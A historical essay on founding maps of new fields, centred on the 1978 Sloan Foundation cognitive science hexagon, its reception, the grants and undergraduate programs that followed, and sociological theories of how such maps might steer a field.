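# Founding Maps of New Sciences: The 1978 Cognitive Science Hexagon, Its Successors and the First Maps of AI Safety

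## What a founding map is and how it could steer a field

A founding map is an early report, list or diagram of the disciplines or problems that make up a new field of research. A famous example is the hexagon in a 1978 report to the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, a private American grant-maker. It represents cognitive science, the joint study of the mind by psychologists, linguists, computer scientists and others, with a discipline at each corner. Researchers drew diagrams of Earth system science and materials science in the 1980s. Since 2014, AI safety researchers have written a series of such documents about their own field, which studies how to prevent harm from AI systems, including accidents, misuse and loss of human control.

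It is easy to establish what a founding map contains but much harder to establish what effect it had. When a field prospers, an early diagram of it looks, in hindsight, like a cause, and it may have been one. A map steered its field if it led funders to pay, universities to teach or employers to hire people they otherwise would not have. But a committee can also draw a field that already exists, in which case the grants and degrees would have come anyway.

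### Kinds of map

Some founding maps show contributing disciplines, as the hexagon does. These disciplines already have university departments, so a reader can quickly see which ones are missing, and their professors can object. Other maps show the parts of the thing studied. The corners of the materials science tetrahedron stand for aspects of a material, so a physicist and a ceramics engineer can both find their work on it although neither discipline appears. The third kind is a list of problems, often called a research agenda, such as "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016). Lists are the easiest maps to act on, because a graduate student can pick a problem and start work the same week. They probably also become outdated fastest, because people solve the problems or find that they were badly posed. Omissions from a list are hard to notice, because a problem nobody has stated has no established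 group of researchers to point out that it is missing.

A map of disciplines does not specify how they should work together. In multidisciplinary work, several disciplines study one subject, each with its own methods. *Goals in Nutrition Science 2025–2030* gives the example of a feeding trial in which researchers collect behavioral, neurobiological, hormonal and cardiovascular data and analyze each set separately. Interdisciplinary work merges theories and methods into a shared approach. The same trial would qualify if the teams built a single model of appetite that included both hormone levels and food choices in one equation. The National Academies' *Facilitating Interdisciplinary Research* (2005) also defines such research by its integration of data, tools and theories. However, *Cross-Disciplinary Research on Learning and Instruction* notes that scholars have no agreed definition of either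 term, and treats interdisciplinary research as a spectrum that runs from borrowing another discipline's method to building a framework valid across disciplines. A line between two disciplines on a map could mean anything along that spectrum, or only that two groups study the same subject.

### Two sociological accounts of new fields

A map of a field also shows what lies outside it. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, asked how scientists separate science from other activities in practice, leaving aside the philosophers' question of what makes science unique. By boundary-work he meant their habit of crediting science with selected characteristics so as to exclude some other activity. One of his cases is phrenology, the doctrine that the bumps on a skull reveal a person's mental faculties. Anatomists in early nineteenth-century Edinburgh argued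 that only trained experts could judge claims about the brain, while the phrenologist George Combe invited the public to look and judge for itself. Combe lost. He failed to obtain the university's chair of logic, the Edinburgh School of Arts kept phrenologists out of its lecture halls, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science would not let him form a section. Scientists also drew the boundary differently for different opponents. John Tyndall, who lectured for science in Victorian London, called it empirical and useful when he was arguing against religion, and theoretical and pure when he was arguing against engineers. Gieryn expected the same style wherever scholars divide disciplines and specialties from one another, but his cases all concern the outer boundary of science, so extending the idea to founding maps is an inference. He saw the boundary take effect in places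 that also matter for founding maps: school curricula that include chemistry but not alchemy, National Science Foundation standards that admit some physicists but no psychics, and the decisions of journal editors.

Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, explain how a new group gets into a field, whereas Gieryn explains how scholars keep others out. They borrow from research on social movements to explain collective efforts to pursue a research program against resistance from other scholars. They propose that such a movement is more likely to emerge when high-status scholars have complaints against the leading ideas. It is more likely to succeed when it can get jobs, funds and organizational backing, when its members have laboratories, conferences or departments in which to meet recruits, and when they frame their ideas to suit the concerns of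 people already in the field. A founding map fits best under framing, though a good one may also help a movement get funds. The theory does not cover maps of fields that nobody resisted, since those fields are not movements in this sense. Frickel and Gross drew their propositions from existing case studies, including failures, and did not test them on a systematic sample. The University of Arizona's *Science Knowledge Innovation Reading List 2026* (2026) still includes the article, near Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014), a post on the philosophy of social science blog Understanding Society, criticizes the article for offering general conditions and little on how particular institutions and funds worked in particular cases. A study of founding maps needs that detail, because the claim that a map steered a field is a claim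 about particular budgets and jobs.

### Four routes from a map to a field

Suppose a foundation convenes a committee on dust, and the committee publishes a diagram of "dust science" with geology, meteorology, lung medicine and building engineering at its corners. The diagram leaves out ecology, although windblown dust fertilizes forests and seas.

A founding map can steer a field most quickly through grant conditions. The foundation requires every team that applies to include people from at least two of the four disciplines, so a meteorologist who had meant to work with an ecologist now has a reason to call the chest clinic instead. The rule works even if nobody believes in dust science, but its effect may end when the money does.

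Degree requirements last longer. One of the grants pays for a master's program, and the planners, who need a syllabus by spring, turn the four corners into four compulsory courses. Whether the students then learn one subject or four depends on the teaching. *Designing an Interdisciplinary Health Course* cites British joint degrees, such as French with Business management, as multidisciplinary learning, in which teachers deliver two subjects without linking them. A dust degree could easily be taught the same way. In either case, the graduates will have studied no ecology, and a few of them will write the next syllabus.

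A map can also affect who gets hired. When a department advertises for a dust scientist with training in two or more of "the core disciplines", the committee's choice of disciplines shapes an appointment that may last thirty years. Hiring is probably the hardest route to open. According to the research-policy newsletter of SSTI, the National Academies report found that policies on hiring, promotion, tenure and resources that favor traditional disciplines impede interdisciplinary research at many institutions. A dust graduate may therefore find permanent jobs only in geology. That would put the field in trouble on Frickel and Gross's account, which *R5* (2023), one reader's notes on their article, summarizes as requiring a movement's members to eventually hold secure academic positions.

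The last route is through how members describe their field. Ten years on, lecturers open the first class with the diagram, and new colleagues introduce themselves as being "from the lung side". Ecologists who study dust still call themselves ecologists and send their papers elsewhere. Frickel and Gross treat this identity, along with the stories members tell about their origins, as part of framing. Self-description steers the field only when it changes someone's grant, course or job, as when people who learned the field from the diagram sit on a panel and turn the ecologist down as off topic. That may happen long after the foundation has lost interest, and any minutes are unlikely to mention the diagram.

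### The rival explanation

The same events in dust science could have happened in the same order even if the diagram caused none of them. The committee's chair might be a meteorologist who has run a workshop with lung physicians, geologists and building engineers for eight years, and who draws the diagram from its attendance list. She also advises the foundation on its awards, and her co-organizer writes the syllabus. In that case, the money would have gone to the people in the workshop anyway, and they would have taught what they knew and hired their own students. Ecology would have been left out because nobody in the workshop knew an ecologist.

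There is good reason to take this version seriously. In Frickel and Gross's theory, movements start with complaints from high-status scholars, the same people whom a foundation would ask to serve on a committee and a university would ask to plan a degree. In *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (Muehlhauser 2014), an interview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI safety, Frickel said that winning ideas are the ones whose champions organize support through networks and alliances. If he is right, the network is the main reason an idea wins, and a diagram is one of the network's products. Frickel also thought that new interdisciplinary fields might come in waves, such as social psychology and criminology in the 1930s and degree programs in women's studies, African American studies and Chicano studies in the 1970s. He called these examples far from comprehensive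 and had no data set to test the idea. But if such waves exist, a committee that draws its map during one will see growth afterwards, whichever disciplines the map includes.

The rival explanation need not hold for a whole field, however. The committee might have had no influence on whether dust science exists but a great deal on whether ecologists belong to it. Members of a network may already agree on its center but be undecided about its edges, where a published diagram could tip the decision. Looking for steering only in a field's total growth would miss this effect.

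### Tests for steering

One test is whether the change came after the map, and long enough after for the map to have caused it. Universities take a year or more to approve a degree, so if a dust degree opens three months after the diagram, somebody had already planned it. A break in a trend is good evidence, for example if joint papers by geologists and physicians rise slowly for a decade and then steeply from the second year of the grants. Passing this test alone proves little, as one of Gieryn's cases shows. He writes that Tyndall's campaign "seems to have improved" the fortunes of science after Tyndall's death in 1893, and cites the £2 million of public money that civil research in Britain received by 1914, 3.6 percent of all civil spending. The money came after the campaign, but the government may have had other reasons to pay for laboratories by then, and Gieryn, whose subject is the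 rhetoric, does not try to exclude them.

Another test is whether later documents copy the map's wording. Common phrases are useless for this, because two committees can both write "an interdisciplinary approach" without having heard of each other. Unusual wording is better evidence, just as editors of old manuscripts use shared mistakes to trace which copies descend from which. If one syllabus lists "building engineering" where every other university has "civil engineering", the term probably came from the dust committee's diagram. Even so, copying shows only that someone had the map, since an applicant can paste the diagram into a proposal for work she had planned years before.

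Evidence that funding depended on the map would be a written condition, some sign that officials enforced it, and an application that failed or changed because of it. A team that added a lung physician between its first application and its second would be excellent evidence. It also matters who awarded the money. If the committee's members made the awards themselves, a condition that matches the diagram may only reflect what they would have preferred without one. It is much harder to explain a funder's use of the map's categories this way if the funder had no part in drawing it.

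The closest thing to an experiment is a comparison of the areas the map omitted with those it named. Frickel and Gross deliberately included failed movements, as Understanding Society observes, because failures allow some reasoning about what would otherwise have happened. Omitted areas allow the same reasoning on a smaller scale. Suppose ecologists and building engineers published equal numbers of dust papers in the year of the diagram, which named only the engineers. If fifteen years later the engineers have grants, courses and posts and the ecologists have none, the map is a plausible reason. If both grew alike, or the engineers dwindled, the map had little effect. Bibliometrics, the study of a field by counting its papers, authors, affiliations and citations, can supply some of the figures. But committees often leave out an area because it is weak, and a weak area might have languished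 anyway, so the comparison is fair only between areas that started level. Counting people by label can also mislead. In Edinburgh the phrenologists stayed outside, but physiological psychology took over some of their ideas without admitting Combe, and a head count of phrenologists would have missed that.

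## The Sloan report and its hexagon, 1976–1978

Cognitive science had a research center, textbooks and at least three names before anyone drew a map of it. The psychologist George Miller took part in most of this early history and later helped to edit the Sloan report. In *The cognitive revolution*, Miller (2003) dated the field's conception to 11 September 1956, the second day of a symposium on information theory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). That day Allen Newell and Herbert Simon presented a computer program that proved theorems in logic, and the linguist Noam Chomsky set out a new theory of grammar and contrasted it with the statistical models then popular. Miller spoke about the limits of short-term memory. He left convinced that experimental psychology, theoretical linguistics and the computer simulation of thought were pieces of a larger whole.

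In 1960 Miller and Jerome Bruner founded the Center for Cognitive Studies at Harvard with money from the Carnegie Corporation. Researchers at Carnegie-Mellon called similar work information-processing psychology, and those at La Jolla, California, called it cognitive science. According to Miller, the name did not really matter until 1976, when the Sloan Foundation became interested.

### The foundation chooses a field

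The foundation usually picked one field and spent heavily on it for a few years, hoping for a breakthrough. In the early 1970s it picked neuroscience, and its grants encouraged researchers from anatomy, physiology, chemistry and psychology to compare their ideas. It then wanted another field to spend a similar sum on. Gardner (1987) pieced together what happened next from published documents and what the foundation's officers told him. His account appears in *Las primeras décadas de la ciencia cognitiva*, the Spanish edition of a chapter from his history of cognitive science.

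In early 1975 the foundation was weighing several fields, and by the end of the year it was seriously discussing the cognitive sciences. In 1976 it invited leading researchers to give their views. Almost all of them came, even if they had to rearrange their schedules, and Gardner suspects that they had heard about the money. A few criticized the new movement. Most called it promising and asked for flexible support for research and training, though, as Gardner points out, they stood to benefit from the funding. The foundation's officers conceded that cognitive science was less mature than neuroscience had been when the foundation began supporting it. They went ahead because they believed that several areas of research were converging and that researchers needed help to share tools and techniques. The foundation decided to spend up to $15 million over five to seven years, and later raised the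 sum to $20 million.

The foundation also settled the name. Miller writes that two of its vice-presidents, Steve White and Al Singer, saw bridging the gap between brain and mind as the next step after neuroscience and chose to call it "cognitive science." They did not coin the term, but they put it on a program worth millions of dollars, which gave people at Harvard and Carnegie-Mellon a good reason to adopt it. The foundation seems to have steered the field here, about two years before the hexagon, though it may have been following a trend. The journal *Cognitive Science* published its first issue in January 1977. Gardner lists it among what followed the foundation's initiative, but a journal takes many months to plan, so its founders may well have chosen the title before they knew of the program.

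Miller heard of the foundation's interest in 1977 from Kenneth Klivington, a member of its staff. As Miller remembers it, Klivington had talked to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence (AI) research, and to others at MIT, and was thinking of recommending that the foundation invest in AI. Miller argued against this, "shamelessly" by his own account, claiming that the foundation would end up paying for computers and that AI was only one part of a much larger movement. The foundation was sensitive at the time to the charge that it had become part of MIT's endowment, which gave it a reason, unrelated to theories of the mind, to favor a broader program.

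It is hard to know how much difference Miller made. He is the only witness, he was writing a quarter of a century later, and he presents the part about Klivington as a recollection. By Gardner's dates, the foundation had been discussing the cognitive sciences for more than a year before Miller stepped in, so a grant for AI alone would have narrowed an already broad plan. Klivington may only have been wondering where the first large sum should go. If Miller did change the foundation's course, he did it by talking to its staff, and the hexagon shows the case that had already persuaded them.

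### One meeting in Kansas City

Miller had told the foundation that cognitive science involved at least six disciplines: psychology, linguistics, neuroscience, computer science, anthropology and philosophy. The foundation accepted this and brought together a committee from the several fields to summarize the state of cognitive science and recommend what to do. The list therefore predated the committee, and members invited as anthropologists or philosophers were unlikely to leave their own disciplines off the map. No member had a professional reason to propose a seventh.

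Ethology was one candidate for a seventh corner. Since the 1930s, ethologists had studied animals in their natural habitats and shown how closely each species' behavior fits its surroundings. Gardner considers this work significant, though outside cognitive science as scholars usually define it, and credits it with widening the range of concepts and methods that students of cognition accepted. But ethology was always more European than American, and a committee advising a New York foundation could easily have overlooked it.

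The committee met once, in Kansas City. Miller recalls that each member knew their own field and had heard of two or three interesting findings in the others. After hours of discussion, the experts in one discipline were no longer willing to make judgments about another. In the end each of them summarized their own field, and Miller and his fellow editors, Samuel Jay Keyser and Edward Walker, "patched together a report". Gardner counts about a dozen authors and another dozen advisers.

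A report written in this way is multidisciplinary, but according to Gardner the committee also used the naming of colors in different cultures to illustrate how disciplines combine their insights. No single discipline could explain color naming alone. An anthropologist can record which color words a people uses, and a linguist can compare the vocabularies of many languages. If the same patterns keep turning up, a psychologist or a neuroscientist can test whether they come from the way human eyes and brains process color.

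The committee defined the field by its goal. In a passage that Gardner quotes, it wrote that a common research objective had brought cognitive science into existence: to discover the mind's capacities for representation and computation, and how these appear in the structure and functioning of the brain. A mind represents something when a state or symbol in it stands for that thing, as a mental image might stand for a house. It computes when it transforms such representations step by step, as a program transforms symbols. Miller repeated the definition almost word for word in 2003, when he wrote that the "original dream" of a unified science still appealed to him, so he may have drafted the original.

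This objective and the list of disciplines do not match well. Half of the objective is about the brain, yet Miller regarded neuroscience as peripheral. Anthropology has a corner on the hexagon, but the objective mentions neither culture nor society, so someone working from the objective alone might well have left anthropology out. Gardner observes that most cognitive scientists tried to keep culture, history, emotion and context out of their problems as far as they could, and that anthropologists working as cognitive scientists did the same.

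### Eleven lines out of fifteen

The hexagon was the report's only figure. It has philosophy at the top, neuroscience at the bottom, and straight lines between some of the corners. Fifteen lines are possible, of which six are sides of the hexagon and nine are diagonals.

Miller says the committee believed that eleven of the fifteen possible links existed in 1978. A line meant that two disciplines already had a well-defined area of joint research that used the tools of both. Cybernetics, for example, used concepts from computer science to model brain functions that neuroscientists had described. By his account, a missing line was not advice for or against joint research.

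Miller names the fields behind four of the lines. The other entries in the table below are reconstructed on the assumption that the committee drew a line wherever two disciplines had a recognized joint field with its own name.

| Pair of disciplines | Joint research in 1978 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science and neuroscience | Cybernetics | Miller |
| Computer science and linguistics | Computational linguistics | Miller |
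| Linguistics and psychology | Psycholinguistics | Miller |
| Anthropology and neuroscience | Evolution of the brain | Miller |
| Computer science and psychology | Computer simulation of thought | Reconstruction |
| Neuroscience and psychology | Neuropsychology | Reconstruction |
| Neuroscience and linguistics | Neurolinguistics | Reconstruction |
| Anthropology and linguistics | Anthropological linguistics | Reconstruction |
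| Anthropology and psychology | Cognitive anthropology | Reconstruction |
| Philosophy and psychology | Philosophy of psychology | Reconstruction |
| Philosophy and linguistics | Philosophy of language | Reconstruction |
| Philosophy and neuroscience | No line | Reconstruction |
| Philosophy and computer science | No line | Reconstruction |
| Philosophy and anthropology | No line | Reconstruction |
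| Anthropology and computer science | No line | Reconstruction |

The history of the period supports most of the reconstructed lines well. Newell and Simon had been simulating human problem-solving on computers since the 1950s. Gardner names neuropsychology among the specialties in the foundation's earlier neuroscience program. He also mentions Stephen Tyler's 1969 textbook *Cognitive Anthropology* and a 1964 anthology by Jerry Fodor and Jerrold Katz that presented Chomsky's approach in philosophy, psychology and linguistics together. Neurolinguistics, the study of how the brain handles language, is the least certain of the seven because neither Miller nor Gardner mentions it by name.

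Independent evidence about the missing line between philosophy and neuroscience comes from Bermúdez, who works from a different version of the figure in his textbook *Cognitive Science* and says that the committee judged the connection weak. The missing line between philosophy and computer science is more surprising. In 1960 the philosopher Hilary Putnam had argued that mental states are related to the brain roughly as a program is related to the machine that runs it, and that this helped to solve, or dissolve, the mind-body problem. Gardner thinks that such ideas brought the empirical work much closer to philosophy. But Putnam used an idea from computing to do philosophy. If a line required the tools of both disciplines, his work would not have qualified, however influential it was.

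If the reconstruction is correct, all four missing lines are diagonals, three of them connecting to philosophy. The hexagon's outline would then be unbroken, and a reader would have to count the lines inside it to notice that any are missing. By 2003 Miller believed that respectable research could be found for all fifteen pairs of disciplines, and that the eleven original links had become much stronger.

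### Three central disciplines and three peripheral ones

Of the six disciplines, Miller saw psychology, linguistics and computer science as central, and neuroscience, anthropology and philosophy as peripheral. At the MIT symposium he had seen the same central three, but with computer simulation in place of computer science, as pieces of a larger whole. *A Model Science*, his review for the London Review of Books, similarly described cognitive science as a federation in which computer scientists had taken the lead, with cognitive psychologists and theoretical linguists not far behind.

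Gardner divides the disciplines in almost the same way, but by how closely each is tied to computers, which he suggests is a measure of how close it is to cognitive science. AI researchers put the computer at the center of their work. Linguists and psychologists had some reservations about this but mostly did not object. Many anthropologists and neuroscientists doubted that the computer was a useful model for the parts of cognition that interested them, and philosophers ranged from wild enthusiasm to fierce skepticism. Bermúdez also says that the committee did not regard neuroscience as very central.

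The drawing shows none of this. The corners of a regular hexagon are all equally far from the center, which is empty. On the reconstruction above, psychology and linguistics have five lines each, neuroscience has four, computer science and anthropology have three each, and philosophy has two. Ranking the fields by number of lines would therefore put neuroscience above computer science, the reverse of Miller's view.

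Miller does not explain why the committee drew the disciplines as equals. It may have been out of politeness, since half of the disciplines on the committee would otherwise have been labeled "peripheral". A figure with neuroscience at the edge would also have conflicted with the foundation's aim of connecting the mind with the brain. The equal corners helped the disciplines that Miller thought peripheral. A philosophy department, for example, could use the figure to claim the same standing as a psychology department.

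The hexagon also gives neuroscience a single corner, like philosophy, although neuroscience was itself a recent combination of specialties such as neurophysiology, neuroanatomy and neurochemistry. The foundation had just spent years encouraging specialists in these areas to talk to one another. Bermúdez also notes the single corner, and adds that the growth of brain research has since made it clear that neuroscience is itself massively interdisciplinary. Miller himself called the division into six fields "institutionally convenient but intellectually awkward", because each had inherited its own way of looking at cognition by historical accident.

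### Two versions of the figure

Readers today are likely to meet the hexagon in one of two versions. The version Miller printed in 2003 labels the computing corner "computer science", and according to its caption, every line represents interdisciplinary inquiry that already existed in 1978. The version Bermúdez adapted from the 1985 English edition of Gardner's book labels that corner "artificial intelligence" and uses unbroken lines for strong ties between disciplines and broken lines for weak ones. Both have the corners in the same order, so they almost certainly descend from the same drawing.

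The label affects who belongs. A university that wanted to cover all six corners could fill the first version's computing corner with any computer scientist interested in language or the brain, but it would need an AI specialist for the second version's. The change is also somewhat ironic, since Miller had talked the foundation out of a program for AI alone, and the later version gave the computing corner entirely to AI.

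"Computer science" is probably the original wording, because Miller edited the report and says he is reproducing its figure. Manera and Tirassa (2010), in an encyclopedia entry that cites the 1978 report for its list of disciplines, also have "computer science", and add in parentheses that it was "later to become artificial intelligence". That remark suggests that later writers changed the label. Gardner had an obvious reason to change it, since his own account treats AI as one of the field's disciplines. But the change may not have been his idea, because a psychologist who listed the six disciplines in print in 1980 already wrote "artificial intelligence" where Miller has "computer science".

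The lines are harder to sort out, partly because Gardner explains the broken ones in two ways. In the key to his figure, they stand for weak ties. In his text, unbroken lines mark connections that already existed, and broken lines mark those that nobody had yet made but that might come in the future. These explanations differ, because a weak tie already exists. The wording in his text fits Miller's account better. The unbroken lines would then be Miller's eleven existing links, and the broken ones would be some or all of the other four pairs, which Miller's figure leaves out. Bermúdez's example of a weak link, between philosophy and neuroscience, fits this reading because that link is also missing from the reconstruction above. But Miller may instead have simplified the figure in 2003 and drawn strong and weak links alike. The Spanish edition of Gardner's chapter is also not fully reliable,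 since it refers to the field's five areas of study in the same sentence in which it calls the figure a hexagon.

The hexagon's solid lines record existing links between fields in 1978. If the broken lines mark links that did not exist yet, the committee was also suggesting to a funder where new ones might develop.

### How readers received the report

In Miller's one-sentence account of the report's reception, the editors submitted it, another committee of experts reviewed it, the Sloan Foundation accepted it, and grants to several universities followed. Gardner thought the report was a serious effort to survey the main lines of research and set out the field's basic premises. But he reports that the scientific community was generally hostile, and that so many people opposed the report so fiercely that it was never published, although publication had been planned.

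The two accounts are compatible, since Miller describes the formal decision of the body that commissioned the report and Gardner describes what cognitive scientists at large thought of it. Each leaves out what the other tells. Miller, as one of the editors, had less reason to dwell on the quarrel, and he calls the report unpublished without saying why. The Sloan Foundation supported Gardner's book, which might have inclined him to be kind to its projects, so his report of widespread opposition to one of them deserves some trust. But he names none of the opponents, and it is hard to tell from his account whether they objected to the summaries, the definition of the field or the hexagon.

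In Gardner's view, the report met hostility because each reader judged it from the standpoint of his own discipline and research program. The committee had tried to be fair to everybody, so most readers felt that their own work had been undervalued. Cognitive scientists also had no agreed set of assumptions or methods, and each tended to project his favorite approach onto the whole field. Gardner concludes that in 1978 it was probably impossible to write a document that all of them would like. This is plausible, but the committee's way of working cannot have helped. A linguist who opened the report would have found linguistics summarized by one or two colleagues with their own opinions about what mattered, and no strong argument for why he should care about the other five summaries.

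Some people were also suspicious of the money. Historians and textbook writers often repeat a joke that cognitive science was only "six disciplines in search of a grant-giving agency", a play on the title of Luigi Pirandello's *Six Characters in Search of an Author*. The line comes from the opening of the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird's article "Mental Models in Cognitive Science", published in the journal *Cognitive Science* in 1980. It refers to "this conference", most likely the first annual meeting of the Cognitive Science Society, held in La Jolla in August 1979. Johnson-Laird mentions the joke as a cynical view of the field, along with the idea that cognitive science was a clever ruse for obtaining research funds, and says that "we should reject" this view.

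The joke only works if the audience knows that there are six disciplines. Johnson-Laird names them a few lines earlier, and apart from the label for computing they match the corners of the hexagon. So within about a year of the unpublished report, a speaker could expect an audience of cognitive scientists to recognize its count of six. He could have got the list directly from Miller, with whom he had worked, so the match does not show that he or many others had read the report.

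The joke has the search backwards. On Gardner's account, the agency went looking for a field and considered several before settling on this one. The researchers came eagerly once it invited them. Gardner records another joke from the time, in which people said they had woken up one day to discover that they had been cognitive scientists all their lives.

Johnson-Laird made fun of the same attitude by comparing it to that of the gentleman in Molière's play who is delighted to learn that he has been speaking prose for forty years. He believed that neither psychology nor AI nor any of the other four disciplines would explain the mind alone, and that explaining it would take a new science based only in part on them. He thought this science did "not quite exist". It had precursors but still lacked a clear identity, and he suggested that the main purpose of the conference might be to work out what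 that identity was.

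## From hexagon to grants, degrees and textbooks, 1978–1993

According to Gardner, the Sloan Foundation first gave small grants for cognitive science to many research institutions, then large ones to a few leading universities. Neither he nor Miller, who mentions "several universities", lists the recipients or their shares of the $20 million, but a few accounts from the universities and elsewhere describe what particular grants paid for.

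### A job, a visitor and a new specialty

Linguists and computer scientists at the University of Massachusetts at Amherst shared a Sloan grant from 1978 to 1980. In *From grammar to meaning*, a collection of linguistics papers, a faculty member recalls that one of the grant's most successful results was hiring Lyn Frazier in 1978 for a new position in psycholinguistics. This is good evidence of steering because it connects a particular grant to a particular job, but it is a beneficiary's memory, and the university might have found another way to pay for the post. The hexagon probably had little to do with the hire, because the committee was still summarizing the state of the field in 1978 and a department needs months to fill a post.

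On the other side of the country, the psychologist Donald Norman used Sloan money to bring together junior scientists with backgrounds in computer science, physics and neuroscience, according to the Golden Goose Award, a prize for federally funded research that turned out to be unexpectedly useful. One of them was Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on AI. According to UC San Diego, he was a visiting scholar there from 1978 to 1980, returned in 1982, and belonged to the Parallel Distributed Processing group. Its leaders, David Rumelhart and James McClelland, modeled thinking with artificial neural networks, computer simulations of many simple, connected units that work a little like neurons. Three federal agencies also supported this research, so the Sloan Foundation deserves only part of the credit. But some of Norman's recruits had trained in physics, which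 has no corner on the hexagon, so the foundation was willing to support people from outside the six disciplines.

Miller writes that one of the smaller grants enabled Michael Gazzaniga, then at Cornell Medical School, to start what has since become cognitive neuroscience, the study of how the brain carries out mental processes such as memory and attention. If so, a minor grant led to one of the program's largest results, in a discipline Miller had considered peripheral. But Miller was writing in 2003, when the specialty had already prospered, and he does not explain what Gazzaniga did with the money.

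A decade later, other funders evidently thought that cognitive neuroscience still needed help. In 1989 the James S. McDonnell Foundation and the Pew Charitable Trusts put up $12 million to "get a new discipline off the ground", as Pennisi wrote in *Two Foundations Collaborate On Cognitive Neuroscience*. More than a dozen universities competed for six three-year awards of $1.2 million each. The winners included the University of Arizona, Dartmouth College, Johns Hopkins University, the Montreal Neurological Institute and a group of institutions in La Jolla, according to the Los Angeles Times article *La Jolla Institutions to Create Brain Research Center*. The two foundations were spending about $4 million a year on this one specialty, as much as the Sloan Foundation had spent on all of cognitive science, although inflation had made each dollar worth less.

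The Scientist's *New Funding for Cognitive Neuroscience* advertised two-year research grants of $30,000 a year, with a preference for work that required at least two subfields to interact. It also announced one-year grants for scientists who wanted postdoctoral training in a field different from their own. A psychologist could use such a grant to learn to record from neurons. Gazzaniga's Sloan grant may have started cognitive neuroscience, but the later program did more that could have supplied the field with researchers.

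### How far the grants could move researchers

The Sloan Foundation required recipients to use its money to promote communication between disciplines. Its officers had already wanted to encourage such communication in 1976, so the condition did not come from the hexagon. The 1978 committee gave them a reason to continue this policy. As Miller describes it, the condition did not list any disciplines, so linguists and computer scientists could meet it by working together, as they did at Amherst, without involving a philosopher or an anthropologist.

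The condition was also easy to meet, since a university could hold a weekly seminar without anyone changing what they worked on. Miller reports that seminars, colloquia and symposia flourished for several years and that many scholars became familiar with other disciplines and tolerant of them, but he does not say that many changed their research.

A later study suggests why that would have been difficult. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the economist Kyle Myers estimated how much money it takes to change the direction of a scientist's work. He used data from the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, which invites applications on topics it chooses and also accepts proposals on any subject. From scientists' responses to the targeted invitations, he found that even a small change of direction required a substantial amount of funding. Myers also estimated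 how productive the grants were, and thought that targeted grants might attract scientists productive enough to more than make up for the extra cost.

Linguists in 1980 differed from medical researchers, and Sloan recipients did not have to take up a topic someone else had chosen. But if switching topics was similarly expensive for the recipients, the foundation's money would have had the most effect on people who had not yet settled into a line of research. Frazier's post was new, and Norman's group consisted of junior scientists. An established professor of psychology could use the money for a seminar and then return to their earlier research.

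The program was supposed to last five to seven years, and Miller places the interactions it stimulated in the early 1980s, so most of the money had probably been spent by the mid-1980s. He thought it unfortunate that the foundation "did not follow up". He adds that some veterans of the period question whether the program succeeded and whether cognitive science now exists. He prefers to speak of the cognitive sciences, in the plural. Gardner, writing much closer to the events, thought the foundation had been a catalyst, but that patrons alone cannot found a discipline or make its members agree about it.

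### One course from each department

Degree programs outlasted the grants. By 1993 more than forty American universities and colleges had undergraduate programs in cognitive science, according to *Undergraduate Education in Cognitive Science* (Stillings, 1993). Neil Stillings, a cognitive scientist at Hampshire College in Massachusetts, wrote the report after chairing a workshop for the National Science Foundation, and surveyed 15 of the programs with an open-ended questionnaire. He took the total from existing lists and did not try to find every program. Brown, MIT and UC San Diego had departments of cognitive science, but most programs drew their teachers from other departments, and some were little more than a course catalog entry overseen by a few designated professors.

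The Sloan Foundation had some direct influence on this teaching through three conferences it funded on cognitive science education, at the University of Rochester, Vassar College and Hampshire, all of which had programs by 1993. Stillings does not report what the participants concluded or whether anyone changed a syllabus afterwards. He says outside money usually helped set up a program. At universities it tended to pay for research and graduate training first, and an undergraduate major came later. Colleges had no graduate program to build on, so a grant for developing courses could decide whether the rest of the faculty accepted a proposed program.

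Most programs required students to take at least one course in each of several areas, which were often the traditional disciplines. Stillings gives the example of one course each in psychology, linguistics, computer science, philosophy and neuroscience. Many teachers supported this rule because they thought a cognitive scientist should know how several disciplines study the mind. According to Stillings, there were also practical reasons for it, since programs had few resources to design new courses and the established departments wanted to protect their enrollment.

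Both reasons would push a planning committee in the same direction. Suppose the linguistics department fears that a new major will take its students and some of its professors' time. If the major requires Introduction to Linguistics, the department gets more students in a course it already teaches, and so has a reason to vote for the plan. The planners get a course they don't have to create. After they make the same bargain with four more departments, their list of requirements will look copied from a map of the field, even if nobody on the committee has seen one.

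Students had to connect the courses themselves. Stillings imagined a student interested in language who took syntax from linguists, psycholinguistics from psychologists and natural language processing from computer scientists. He thought a single course of one or two terms could tie much of this material together and add some philosophy and research on neural networks. Few programs had the support to develop such courses, and suitable textbooks and software were scarce. Professors sometimes complained that graduate students with cognitive science degrees knew a little about everything but nothing in depth. Stillings suspected this was partly because assembling a curriculum from existing courses was inefficient.

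Methods requirements made the crowding worse. Programs commonly asked students to learn statistics and experimental design, computer programming, and some logic or formal linguistics, and many also asked for calculus and linear algebra. Stillings estimated that a full list could take up seven or eight courses, well over half of a major. Most programs therefore let one course meet two requirements, so that syntax, for example, could count toward both language and formal methods.

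### Vassar as an example

Vassar College shows how far a small institution could go beyond this rule. Its program drew teachers from the departments of psychology, computer science, philosophy, biology, and anthropology, which supplied the linguistics. All majors took five courses designed to combine the disciplines, starting with an introduction to the field. A course on perception and action included some hands-on work with robots, and another covered knowledge and cognition. The methods course focused on one research problem each term, and the topic of the advanced seminar also changed each term.

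Students then took statistics and experimental design from the psychology department and chose one of four tracks: formal models, language, learning and development, or cross-species studies. Each track required seven more courses from the cooperating departments. Finally, every student wrote a thesis. So even at Vassar, which Stillings chose as an example of a mature, well-supported program, departments supplied eight of the thirteen courses.

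The tracks, however, follow topics rather than disciplines. The one in cross-species studies also gave animal minds a place in the major that they lacked in the hexagon, which had no corner for ethology. Vassar's teachers could add the subject because they included biologists, and they did not need to persuade anyone in New York or Washington that it belonged to cognitive science.

Programs like this one were popular with their teachers but attracted few students. Stillings found that a typical program drew 1 or 2 percent of each class, and a college with fewer than 2,000 students might average four or five majors a year, with none in some years. A program that small could hardly ask for many courses of its own, and its best chance of filling them was to attract students from other majors.

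### New research and teachers who had trained before it

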